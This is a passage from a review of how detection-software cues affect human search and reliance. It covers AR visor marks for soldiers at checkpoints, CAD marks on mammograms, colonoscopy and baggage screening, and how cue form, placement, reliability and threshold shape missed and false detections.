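People might trust a mark on the object itself more than the same information shown elsewhere, simply because the mark seems to be part of the scene. Warden and colleagues suggested something similar about the helmet arrow. But existing experiments can't separate this effect from others. Yeh and Wickens varied the cue's reliability and the scene's realism, but not whether the cue lay over the scene. Yeh and colleagues did vary the cue's position when they compared helmet and handheld displays, but the difference they found was in detection, which scanning and clutter can explain.

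Holbrook and colleagues found that participants changed their answers about as often for a life-sized robot in the room as for the same robot projected on a screen. This is weak evidence against the idea that vividness alone persuades people. But both versions of the robot were separate from the picture being judged, so the result concerns the adviser's presence, not the position of the advice.

A direct test would keep the information the same and change only where it appears. But a box on an object also shows people where to look, which a handheld display does less precisely. The checkpoint task avoids this problem because only one soldier approaches at a time, so everyone knows which soldier the assessment concerns. An experimenter could show the same row of dots above the soldier's head, at a fixed place on the visor, or on a tablet. The assessments, their errors, and the size and brightness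 of the dots would be identical in all three conditions.

The fixed position on the visor matters most in this design. Soldiers using a tablet have to look away from the figure, so if they follow wrong assessments less often, the cause could be a fresh look at the figure rather than lower trust. When both versions appear on the visor, the difference in looking away nearly disappears. Within each condition, half of the soldiers could receive assessments that are right 95% of the time and the other half assessments that are right 75% of the time, to show whether position matters as much as reliability. Varying the realism of the scene as well would show how its effect compares with the effects of position and reliability.

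Each soldier would also judge some figures with no assessment. Before and after the trials, each would estimate how often the assessment is right. If soldiers give higher estimates when the dots are above the figure, having them in view raises trust. If they give the same estimates but follow more of the wrong assessments, having the dots in view raises reliance but not trust, perhaps because the assessment is harder to ignore. If they follow more right assessments but no more wrong ones, the position makes the information easier to use.

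Such a test would be feasible but would need many soldiers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in how often soldiers follow wrong assessments, an experimenter needs about 385 judgments of wrong assessments in each condition. If assessments are right 75% of the time, a soldier who completes 40 trials judges ten wrong ones, so each condition needs at least 39 soldiers. In practice it needs more, because an experimenter learns less from ten judgments by one person than from ten by different people. At 95% reliability, the same 40 trials include only two wrong assessments, so each condition would need nearly 200 soldiers.

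## Checking the laboratory against medicine and security screening

Participants in the military experiments used an unfamiliar cue for an hour or two. Radiologists have had marked images since 1998, when regulators approved the first software for marking mammograms. Surgeons, endoscopists and airport screeners now use marked images too. Work in these fields can show whether the laboratory effects persist with training, routine use and real consequences.

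### Circles on imitation mammograms

Errors on real mammograms are hard to count because radiologists don't know they have missed a cancer unless it shows up on a later scan or causes symptoms (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, therefore used images with known answers, tracking the eyes of 47 untrained people as they searched for a letter T among Ls against visual noise. CAD marks appeared on 75% of the targets and 10% of the other letters.

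In their first experiment, the marks improved detection overall. But people examined less of the marked images, and they missed unmarked targets in them more often than similar targets in images without marks. In a second experiment, the marks gave information about what an object was instead of where a target might be, and did not improve performance. People again examined less of the image, but they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. A narrower search doesn't always lead to more misses, so eye tracking alone can't show that a cue does harm.

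Half of the images in this early work contained a target. Fewer than 1% of real screening mammograms contain a cancer, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before reporting anything.

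In *Worse in real life* (2020), Drew, Guthrie and Reback tested whether marks do more harm when targets are rare. Thirty students searched images with and without marks, with targets in either 50% or 10% of the images, according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*. The students were much less likely to find a target the software had left unmarked, and this drop in detection was larger when targets were rarer. Drew and colleagues suggest that the students came to expect a mark on every target and so demanded more evidence for anything unmarked.

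That expectation can be reasonable. In each condition of Kunar's experiments, 100 of the 1,000 mammograms contained a cancer. The software drew a box on 80 of those 100, though in the wrong place on 20 of them, and on 225 of the 900 normal images. Of the 695 images without a box, 20 therefore contained a cancer, or about 3%, compared with 10% of all images. Spending less time on images without a box is sensible, even if readers then miss more of those 20 cancers.

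Marks might also do harm just by drawing attention. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, separated this effect from reliance on the marks. They analysed data from 163 people in three groups, who also searched for a T among Ls. When a T was present, a red circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for another. In the remaining cases, the circle surrounded an L. The third group saw no circles.

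People without circles found 63% of the Ts. When the circle was on an L, people with the usually accurate circle found only 42%, while people with the usually inaccurate one found 62%. The two circles were equally visible, so the harm came from relying on the circle, as it seemed to in Nicoll's virtual-reality experiment. Participants weren't told how accurate the circles were and apparently learned it from experience, including 50 practice trials with feedback. The usually accurate circle still helped overall, since people with it found 78% of the Ts.

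Wrong marks can also change how people judge something they have already seen. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that untrained readers were more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the software's mark. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a later report from the same laboratory, readers more often mistook cancers for benign masses when a mark was wrong. This effect appeared in only some of the laboratory's experiments, so it is less certain than the effect on search.

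### Searching before the marks appear

If marks draw attention away from the rest of an image, software could hide them until the reader has searched the whole image. In a second experiment by Drew and colleagues, 31 new participants saw the software's assessment of a region only after they had clicked on it. Unlike in the first experiment, using the software did not make participants miss more of the targets that it had missed, and it gave them a small benefit at 10% prevalence.

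Drew and colleagues compared each system with unaided search but not with the other. Kunar compared the two directly in two experiments with untrained readers. When readers could choose whether to see the marks after an initial search, they asked for them on only 34% of trials. When the marks always appeared after the initial search, readers missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared immediately, with no increase in false alarms.

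A reader who knows that marks are coming may search less carefully at first. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with untrained observers. According to Kunar, the observers' eyes covered less of the image in a first search when marks would follow than when there were no marks. Hiding the marks at first may therefore protect people from wrong advice without making their first look fully independent.

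### Surgeons who missed a screw

Almost all of these readers were students or other people with no medical training. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) had 32 surgeons and trainees guide an endoscope to a target point in a cadaver (*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*). Fifteen saw anatomical structures outlined over the endoscope's picture, and 17 saw the picture alone. The experimenters had placed two unexpected findings near the target, a serious complication and a loose screw.

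| | With AR outlines | Without outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 0 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed the screw | 1 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Median distance from the target point | 2.1 mm | 4.1 mm |

The outlines roughly halved the distance from the target, but almost everyone who had them missed both findings. Most people without the outlines also missed each finding, so the overlay worsened an existing problem. The groups were small, and zero detections out of 15 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 20%.

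The experiment only partly meets Hults and colleagues' criteria for a test of inattentional blindness. Surgeons have a general reason to watch for complications, so the complication was not wholly unexpected. The screw is a better test, but anyone who had noticed the complication might then have watched for other surprises.

Dixon and colleagues also didn't test a group whose outlines gave no guidance, so the misses could have come from clutter on the picture, from following the outlines, or from both. Later surgical research found that mental workload significantly affected what people missed, but AR guidance did not. The screw result is therefore a strong reason for caution about one overlay and task, but it doesn't establish how much AR overlays in general make surgeons miss.

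### The mammography record

Early software for marking mammograms gave disappointing results. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted it. After adoption, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms (*p* = .09), with no matching rise in detection of invasive cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that the older software's benefits could not justify its use in screening.

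Newer software has a much better record. Lång's team ran a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* that radiologists detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it (*p* = .031). In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

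These percentages depend on how many cancers came to light. The detected share is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

where interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The published rates imply 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

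Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, some might never have caused symptoms, and some could be due to chance. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening does not increase interval cancers by more than the researchers' 20% margin compared with double reading, but weaker evidence that it prevents dangerous misses.

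### What the Swedish radiologists saw

The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as was normal in the region.

Radiologists saw the score first, then read the images without marks, and turned the marks on at the end. Only examinations scoring 8 or more could have marks, and each mark had its own score from 1 to 98. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the software was obviously wrong.

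Lång and colleagues intended the scores to bias the radiologists. They expected radiologists to want more evidence before recalling a woman when her examination had a low score, which would reduce false alarms, and less evidence when the score was high, which would reduce misses. The trial therefore tested a deliberate shift in the response criterion together with the marks, the sorting of cases and the change in the number of readers, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks.

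The radiologists didn't always follow the software. In the first 40,000 examinations with AI, the software put 490 in the highest-scoring group. Radiologists recalled 189 of those women, 136 of whom had cancer. They didn't recall the other 301, despite the instruction to recall by default. Some of those 301 may have had cancers that appeared later, but recalling all 490 women would have caused up to 301 more false alarms.

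Catching cancers that the software misses is a different skill, because radiologists must search areas where they know it found nothing.

The trial's main result can't show whether they did this well. Suppose the software had flagged 370 of the 420 cancers in the AI group and missed 50. The table gives invented results for two teams of radiologists.

| | Flagged cancers found | Overlooked cancers found | All cancers found |
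|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 308 of 370 | 30 of 50 | 338 of 420 (80.5%) |
| Team B | 328 of 370 | 10 of 50 | 338 of 420 (80.5%) |

Both teams match the Swedish result. If unaided radiologists would have found 30 of the 50 cancers the AI overlooked, team A finds just as many of them, while team B misses 20 more. Team B's overall result does not show this loss because the team finds more of the cancers the AI flagged.

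Lång and colleagues' figures by risk score are mildly reassuring. Earlier studies applied the same version of the software to past screening examinations and found that 10% to 13% of the cancers detected at screening had scores below 10. In the first part of the Swedish trial, the share was 15% (36 of 244). If the radiologists had largely stopped searching examinations with lower scores, that share should have fallen.

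But the earlier studies covered different women, and 30 of the 36 cancers had scores of 8 or 9, so they could have had marks. The hardest test is the group with scores of 1 to 7, which never had marks. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women in that group, or about one in 5,000. There may have been very few cancers to find, or the radiologists may have missed some.

Because the women were randomised, researchers could find out. They could run the software on mammograms from the women screened without AI, identify the cancers it would have scored low, and compare how often radiologists in the two groups found such cancers at screening. If detection was lower in the AI group after allowing for the difference in the number of readers, the software had made its own misses harder to catch.

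### Radiologists with wrong advice

A smaller experiment tested radiologists more directly by deliberately giving them some wrong advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they had supposed AI results, which were wrong for 12 patients.

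The radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormalities that the software overlooked when they read the images without AI, and 33% when they saw that the software had reported nothing. For patients whom the software wrongly flagged, the rate of needless follow-up decisions rose from 51% without AI to 86% with it. The same radiologists read the same images with and without the wrong advice, so this comparison isolates the harm better than the Swedish trial does.

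In one session the software also outlined the suspicious region. Radiologists then missed 20.7% of the abnormalities that the software overlooked, fewer than when they saw only its verdict. The verdict alone was therefore enough to cause harm. It may be worse than a verdict with a location, perhaps because it gives radiologists nothing specific to check.

The miss rates come from six people reading only four X-rays. The unaided session always came first, and nearly one in seven AI results was wrong. The radiologists also knew that no patient's care depended on their answers. The experiment shows that professional training doesn't protect people from wrong advice, but the increase in misses may be different in a working clinic.

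### Does unaided skill decline?

Every effect described so far occurs while people are using the software or expect it to appear. Loss of skill is different because it would remain when the software was off. To test for it, researchers must compare people's unaided performance before and after a period of using the software. A radiologist who misses more unmarked cancers while using the software could still read scans as well as ever without it, and one who misses no more than before could still have lost skill.

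The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. The doctor steers a camera through the bowel while software draws boxes around possible polyps in the live video, which makes colonoscopy medicine's closest counterpart to a soldier's visor. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

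Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of initial skill can't explain the drop.

However, the study was observational, so the drop could also reflect changes in doctors' workloads, the mix of patients or other conditions at the centres over the same months. A drop within three months also looks more like a change in habit than the loss of an ability that took years to acquire. Doctors who are used to a box appearing may look less actively when none can appear. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether detection recovers after a few weeks without the software. Patients are worse off in either case, but a lost habit should be much easier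 to restore.

The Swedish mammography trial is a partial check, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, detection should have fallen in the group without AI, and the comparison would have exaggerated the AI's benefit.

There is no sign that the radiologists' detection without AI declined. Lång and colleagues planned the trial around a detection rate of 5 per 1,000, based on the existing programme, and the group without AI had a rate of 5.0 per 1,000 over 20 months. The planning figure is rounded, and the 95% interval for the trial's rate runs from 4.4 to 5.6, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The radiologists also kept practising without AI about half the time, which may have preserved their skill. But the Polish doctors still did some examinations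 without AI too, so regular practice alone may not be enough.

Radiologists could also come to rely more on the software as they use it. Screening with AI detected 20% more cancers than screening without it among the trial's first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better and come to trust it more. Growing trust helps as long as the software keeps improving detection, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could lead to over-reliance in the long run.

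Eye-tracking studies have found mixed effects while the cues are in use. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time for polyp detection and eye gaze*, showed colonoscopy videos to 21 people with different levels of experience. With the software's marks on, their eyes travelled a shorter distance, but they did not react to polyps any faster, even though the software detected polyps sooner than people did.

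In bowel scans, by contrast, marks drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner and led them to spend more time on the scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015). Radiologists can study a scan for as long as they want, while the view from a moving camera soon passes. This may explain why marks led radiologists to take longer but led people viewing the moving camera's images to look around less.

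### Alarms on airport baggage

Airport screeners face a problem more like the soldier's than the radiologist's. They have seconds for each bag, and real bombs are extremely rare and deliberately hidden. Some X-ray machines mark areas of a bag that might contain explosives, and the screener decides whether the alarm is justified.

Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without help. Automated marks on the X-ray images improved only their detection of bare explosives, which are harder to recognize because they have no wires or detonator. The marks helped screeners with less than a year's experience detect both.

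In a further comparison, the machine's alarms counted automatically and screeners could not dismiss them. The combined system detected more explosives this way than when screeners judged each alarm, with slightly more false alarms. Screeners must therefore have dismissed some correct alarms, which is the opposite of automation bias. They had too little confidence in a useful cue, or couldn't see for themselves what had triggered it.

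The Swedish radiologists also often rejected high scores, but their rejections prevented many false alarms, while the screeners' rejections let explosives through. Being free to overrule a mark is valuable only if a person can tell good marks from bad ones, and screeners have little visual evidence to judge by when an explosive is bare.

### Time, rarity, feedback and a second pair of eyes

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The image doesn't change, so the radiologist can search it first without marks and then with them. A soldier with three seconds, or a driver approaching a pedestrian, has no time for a second search. If hiding the marks at first contributed to the Swedish results, those results are weak evidence about a visor that shows its boxes immediately.

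Time also affects whether people can correct mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people respond faster when targets are rare and so miss many of them, but miss far fewer if they can correct their answers. Later experiments cited by Kunar found that hasty key presses can't explain all of the misses. A radiologist can return to an image before signing the report, and a soldier may be able to look back at a doorway, but a driver who has passed a junction can't go back to check it.

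The tendency to miss rare targets probably carries over beyond the laboratory. It appears when people search letters, baggage and mammograms, and Kunar cites a test in a working clinic in which trained readers missed a cancer 30% of the time when experimenters had added it to their normal caseload. A soldier on a quiet posting or a driver on an empty road should therefore miss more targets than the checkpoint experiments suggest, because those experiments included a target on most trials.

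The meaning of an unmarked region is less likely to carry over from medicine to combat or driving. Radiologists detected a cancer in only about one in 5,000 of the low-scoring Swedish examinations, so spending less effort on them was reasonable. Unlike a tumour, an enemy can learn that the software overlooks people in doorways and put more fighters there, which makes the absence of a box less reassuring than past accuracy figures suggest. Drivers don't face this danger, but the failures of software in cars may cluster on one kind of hazard, such as pedestrians in dark clothing.

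When Swedish radiologists recalled a woman, follow-up tests soon showed whether she had cancer, but a cancer they missed might take two years to surface. They therefore learned much more about the software's marks they followed than about the cancers that both they and the software missed. Feedback is similarly uneven for a soldier, who quickly learns whether a marked man he stops is armed but may never learn that he let an unmarked, armed man pass.

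Airports have a partial remedy. Their machines can insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often, and then alert screeners to any they missed. An army could do something similar in a training simulator by including armed figures that the software leaves unmarked, but it would be far too dangerous for a visor to show fictional enemies on a real street.

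Kunar and colleagues found in earlier work that two people searching the same mammograms missed fewer cancers than one. Searching separately made them more willing to report a rare target, while searching together made them better at telling cancers from normal tissue. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists read every examination that the software considered most dangerous, and a consensus meeting could settle difficult cases. But only one radiologist read 92% of the examinations with AI, so the trial shows that a second reader isn't always necessary when software sorts the cases well.

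Drivers usually work alone, while soldiers work in groups, but a second soldier with the same visor sees the same boxes and the same unmarked doorway. A squad would need at least one member to watch without the cues, or with cues from different software, to get the benefit of an independent reader.

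## Choosing the form, precision and reliability of a cue

Designers can choose how detection software's marks look, where they sit, how many appear and when, even though they can't remove every error from the software. Most experiments on these choices have tested whether people find what the software has marked, but few have tested whether they also find what it has missed.

### Boxes or soft highlights

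A box gives every marked object the same emphasis, regardless of the software's confidence in each one. Its outline also adds clutter beside the object the person has to judge, although a designer can leave a gap between the two. Kneusel and Mozer (2016) add in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* that human experts typically reject this kind of marking.

Their alternative, soft highlighting, makes each region of an image stand out in proportion to the software's confidence that the region contains a target. They wanted the person and the software together to do better than either alone. In their experiments with synthetic and natural images, people searched better with soft highlights than with boxes.

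Unlike ordinary boxes, soft highlights have no hard edge and show how confident the software is. Testing a box that grew brighter with confidence would help separate the effects of these two differences. The glow in Gardony and colleagues' checkpoint study had a soft edge but did not show confidence. It did not help the guards, though its grainy texture may be the reason.

There are other reasons to doubt that a benefit found with still images would also appear on a visor. Software scores a still image once, but it has to score a moving scene many times a second, and the score for one man can rise and fall as he turns or passes behind a car. If the highlight follows every change, it flickers, and flicker attracts attention regardless of what it means. Averaging the scores over half a second would steady the highlight but delay marking a new threat by about as long.

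Hardware also limits the choice of cue. Most see-through displays can only add light, so they can't make a suspicious region stand out by dimming everything around it, as software can on a monitor. The designer has to brighten the region instead, and a faint glow disappears against a sunlit wall.

### Yes-or-no marks or graded ones

A designer can show confidence without soft edges, for example by varying a mark's colour or brightness. To see what a plain box leaves out, suppose that one figure in 100 is armed, and that the software boxes 90% of armed figures and 10% of unarmed ones. A figure's odds of being armed change according to

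odds after the mark = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the mark appears on armed figures than on unarmed ones. Here it is 90/10, or 9. The odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so about 8% of boxed figures are armed.

But two identical boxes can come from very different scores. If a score is twice as common among armed figures as among unarmed ones, the figure has a 2% chance of being armed, and if it is 50 times as common, the chance is 34%. A soldier who sees only boxes has to treat both figures as 8% risks, and so spends too long on the first and not long enough on the second.

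Experiments with untrained people and artificial images support this reasoning. People generally performed better with graded marks than with yes-or-no marks, and the advantage was similar whether targets were common or rare. However, the simulated software in those experiments used a signal that people could not see, so its confidence always gave them new information. Software that relies on the same view as the soldier may add less information, because a figure in deep shadow is hard for both to judge.

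The advantage also hasn't yet appeared with a moving figure, since the graded threat assessments in Gardony and colleagues' second checkpoint experiment did not clearly reduce errors.

Graded marks might help people notice some targets that boxes would leave unmarked. With boxes, a man who scores just below the cut-off gets no mark, the same as a man the software has ruled out. With graded marks, he would get a faint one, which might prompt a second look. This would help only with near misses. If the software gives the man in the doorway a score close to zero, neither design marks him visibly, and soft highlighting could make him less noticeable than before by brightening everything else.

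### How far a mark can be from its target

Software can identify the right man and still draw the mark in the wrong place. The cause may be a poor estimate of his position, slow processing, a limited display or a badly calibrated headset. Slow processing matters most when the wearer's head is turning. At 60 degrees a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds displaces the mark by

60 × 0.05 = 3 degrees.

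US Army researchers measured how much such errors impair target search in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019). Eighteen soldiers searched for a person with a rifle among unarmed people. They sat at a desk and steered a simulated infrared sensor with hand grips, rather than wearing a headset. The figures stood on open ground in an arc 60 degrees wide, and the soldiers had 90 seconds to put the crosshair on the armed one. Some trials had no cue, and in the others the cue was either exactly right or off by 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees.

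At the longest of three ranges, the soldiers found the armed figure in time on 81% of trials without a cue and on every trial with a perfect one. The perfect cue also cut their search time by about 60%. Searches took one second longer with a cue that was 1 degree off than with a perfect cue, a difference that could be due to chance, and 8.4 seconds longer with a cue that was 4 degrees off. The soldiers were still 23 seconds faster with the cue that was 4 degrees off than with no cue.

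At the shortest range, no error made a reliable difference. At the middle range, the researchers report that a 4-degree error significantly slowed the soldiers, by 3.1 seconds (*p* = .035), but that *p*-value doesn't meet the stricter threshold of .008 they had set for follow-up tests.

Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, repeated the test with cue errors of 1, 3 and 5 degrees, a 60-second limit and crowds of different densities. They analysed data from 29 soldiers. They call the ranges close, intermediate and distant, but the number of figures that fitted in the sensor's view implies distances of about 150, 500 and 1,000 metres. The table shows how much longer the soldiers took with an inaccurate cue than with a perfect one. The numbers in brackets, calculated from those distances, show how far to the side of the target the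 mark would have been.

| | About 150 m | About 500 m | About 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue off by 1° | 0.2 s (3 m) | 0.6 s (9 m) | 3.1 s (17 m) |
| Cue off by 3° | 0.5 s (8 m) | 2.1 s (26 m) | 7.9 s (52 m) |
| Cue off by 5° | 0.3 s (13 m) | 3.4 s (44 m) | 8.4 s (87 m) |
| No cue | 4.5 s | 14.0 s | 21.2 s |

At the longest range, a cue that missed the target by 87 metres still gave the soldiers about 60% of the time saving of a perfect one, because it reduced the area they had to search. A soldier who knows that the error is at most 5 degrees needs to search only 5 degrees on either side of the mark, a sixth of the full arc. In a pilot experiment with a smaller arc, Graybeal and colleagues had found that a cue 4 degrees off was hardly better than no cue at the longest range. How accurate a cue needs to be therefore depends on how much ground the soldier would otherwise have to search.

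The sensor's zoom may explain why the delay at the longest range grew so much when the cue's error rose from 1 to 3 degrees, and so little when it rose from 3 to 5. Soldiers needed the zoom at that range, and the zoomed view was 2.7 degrees wide. If they centred it on a cue that was 1 degree off, the armed figure was still in view, but with an error of 3 or 5 degrees they had to steer the sensor to find him.

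The cue helped more in denser crowds. At the longest range, soldiers without a cue found the armed figure on 93% of trials when people stood 20 metres apart, but on only 39% when they stood half a metre apart. A perfect cue saved 13 seconds in the sparsest crowd and 28 in the densest. The 28-second saving is probably an underestimate, because most unaided searches of the densest crowd reached the time limit.

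A misplaced mark could also lead a soldier to pick the wrong person, but the 2024 experiment could not detect this well. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 1.35 degrees of the target, a window that contained about 94 people in the densest crowd at the longest range. The 2019 experiment is more informative because soldiers had to aim within half a metre of the target, and they did so on more than 99% of the trials they finished in time. But nobody in either experiment held a tool that looked like a rifle. On a street, a 5-degree error would move a box by nearly two metres at a distance of 20 metres, so the box could land on a man with a shovel and make him look more suspicious.

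Each scene in these experiments contained only one threat, and on trials with a cue the software always marked it, though sometimes in the wrong place. The results therefore provide no evidence about targets that the software fails to mark. If precise marks hold attention more strongly than vague ones, better placement could make unmarked targets easier to miss.

### How often a mark must be right

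The same Army laboratory also tested cues that were wrong altogether. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of still grassland scenes, with no time limit. Software marked suspected targets with tank icons. In half of the design, its only errors were misses, which left some tanks unmarked, and in the other half they were false alarms, which put icons on some houses. Each person searched with six versions of the software, from 25% to 100% reliable, and also without any help.

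False alarms did far more harm than unmarked tanks. People whose software marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose software left tanks unmarked, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even a fairly small share of false marks made them miss more tanks than they did without help, although every tank was marked. When the software left tanks unmarked, people missed no more tanks than they did without help. The harm from false alarms increased with distance.

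Search times suggest why. People spent less time on each scene as false marks became more common, and more time as missing marks did. Monfort and colleagues think that people with false marks gave up, while people with missing marks, who reported more fatigue, worked harder to make up for the software's failures.

However, the two groups did not search for the same number of real tanks. In the group whose software produced false alarms, the number fell with the software's reliability, from 36 in the block with perfect software to nine in the block with the worst. The other group always had 36. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so rarity may explain some of the harm at low reliability. It can't as easily explain the harm at high reliability, where most of the tanks remained.

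"Reliability" also meant something different for each group. It was the share of marks that were correct for one group, and the share of tanks that were marked for the other. An army that asks for "85% reliable" software without saying which it means could receive either of two very different products.

The results for missing marks provide some indirect evidence about uncued targets. At 25% reliability, 27 of the 36 tanks had no icon. If the icons on the other nine had drawn much attention away from the 27, people should have missed more tanks overall than they did unaided, and they did not. At 85% reliability, which is closer to that of software an army might buy, only six tanks had no icon, so people could have missed several more of them without much effect on the total. The tanks were also common, expected and all of one kind, and other experiments have found little harm under those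 conditions too.

Monfort and colleagues conclude that no single level of reliability is enough for every task. The required reliability was higher for software prone to false alarms, and higher again for distant targets, which people couldn't easily check for themselves. They suggest that if software is unreliable at long range, designers could have it mark only nearby targets and tell soldiers to search for distant ones themselves. This would give soldiers a clear reason to search the unmarked area, but the researchers didn't test the idea.

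### Pairing a direction with a place

A precise mark, such as a box, is useless until the suspected target is in view. The headset in Warden's second experiment had a view 43 degrees wide, about an eighth of the full circle around the wearer. If the target is outside that view, the wearer needs another cue to know which way to turn.

Warden found that pairing a general cue with a precise one helped most in this situation. On the wide monitor, where people could see the whole scene, the direction was less useful. The Army researchers had already built such a pair into their simulations. A ring at the edge of the sensor display showed which way to turn, and a second mark appeared above the target. They never tested either cue alone, so the time savings in the table are for the two together.

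Wrong pairs misled people only slightly more than wrong single cues did. People missed no more of the uncued explosives with pairs than with single cues, but this isn't evidence that pairs protect against such misses.

On Warden's account of attention, people can spread their attention over a wide area or narrow it to a point. A vague cue should encourage them to spread it, and a precise cue to narrow it. A designer could therefore show only the general direction at first and add the precise mark a few seconds later. The soldier would then search the area around the suspected target instead of going straight to it, and might notice the man in the doorway if he were nearby. This would delay the soldier on every marked target, and it would not help the soldier notice a threat in the opposite direction.

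### How many candidates to mark

Detection software usually gives each object a score and marks the ones above a threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer armed people unmarked, but it puts more boxes on unarmed people. If *p* is the prevalence of armed figures, *H* the share of them that the software marks and *F* the share of unarmed figures that it marks, the share of marks that are right is

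*pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

The invented numbers below are for one piece of software that scans 10,000 figures at each of three thresholds. Its sensitivity (*d′*) is about 2.6 at all three.

| Threshold | Armed figures marked | Unarmed figures marked | Marks that are right if 1 figure in 4 is armed | Marks that are right if 1 in 100 is armed | Armed figures left unmarked if 1 in 100 is armed |
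|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 2% | 92% | 26% | 30 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 75% | 8% | 10 |
| Loose | 98% | 30% | 52% | 3% | 2 |

The software is equally good at telling armed figures from unarmed ones in every cell of this table. At the middle threshold, moving it from a battle to a quiet town alone cuts the share of its marks that are correct from 75% to 8%. A developer who tests software on scenes full of targets will therefore greatly overestimate how often its marks will be right on patrol.

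Prevalence also affects how many false marks a looser threshold adds. Going from the middle threshold to the loose one adds about seven false marks for each extra armed figure marked if one figure in four is armed, but about 250 if one in 100 is. A soldier who spends two seconds on each false mark would need more than eight minutes to check those 250.

Signal detection theory gives a rule for setting the threshold. The software should mark a figure when the likelihood ratio of its score is greater than

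[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (cost of a false mark / cost of a missed target).

If one figure in 100 is armed, and missing an armed figure is 100 times as bad as marking an unarmed one, this comes to 99 × 1/100, or about 1, which is the middle threshold. If false marks were worse than that, because soldiers might shoot the people marked, the threshold should be stricter.

But this rule treats the mark as the final decision, and a soldier who sees it on a visor still has to decide how to act. Suppose that with the strict threshold, soldiers correctly identify 95% of the armed figures that have marks and 40% of those that don't. Of every 100 armed figures, they find 66.5 of the 70 with marks and 12 of the 30 without, or 78.5 in all. With the loose threshold, nearly every armed figure has a mark, so soldiers will do better only if they identify at least 79% of the marked ones. If one figure in 100 is armed,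 they would have to do this while 97% of the marks they check are false. Monfort and colleagues' results suggest that many people would not.

Lowering the threshold is therefore the most direct way to reduce the number of uncued targets, but people may ignore the targets that are newly cued. Some sensors under development would let soldiers set the threshold themselves. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting this, providing training, or both. Soldiers have an obvious reason to choose a low threshold, since missing an enemy could get them killed. They may not notice if the choice backfires, because people in the experiment trusted the software about equally whichever kind of error it made.

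### Practising with failures

Soldiers who train with good software may never see it fail. If it fails on a share *f* of trials, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* trials is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

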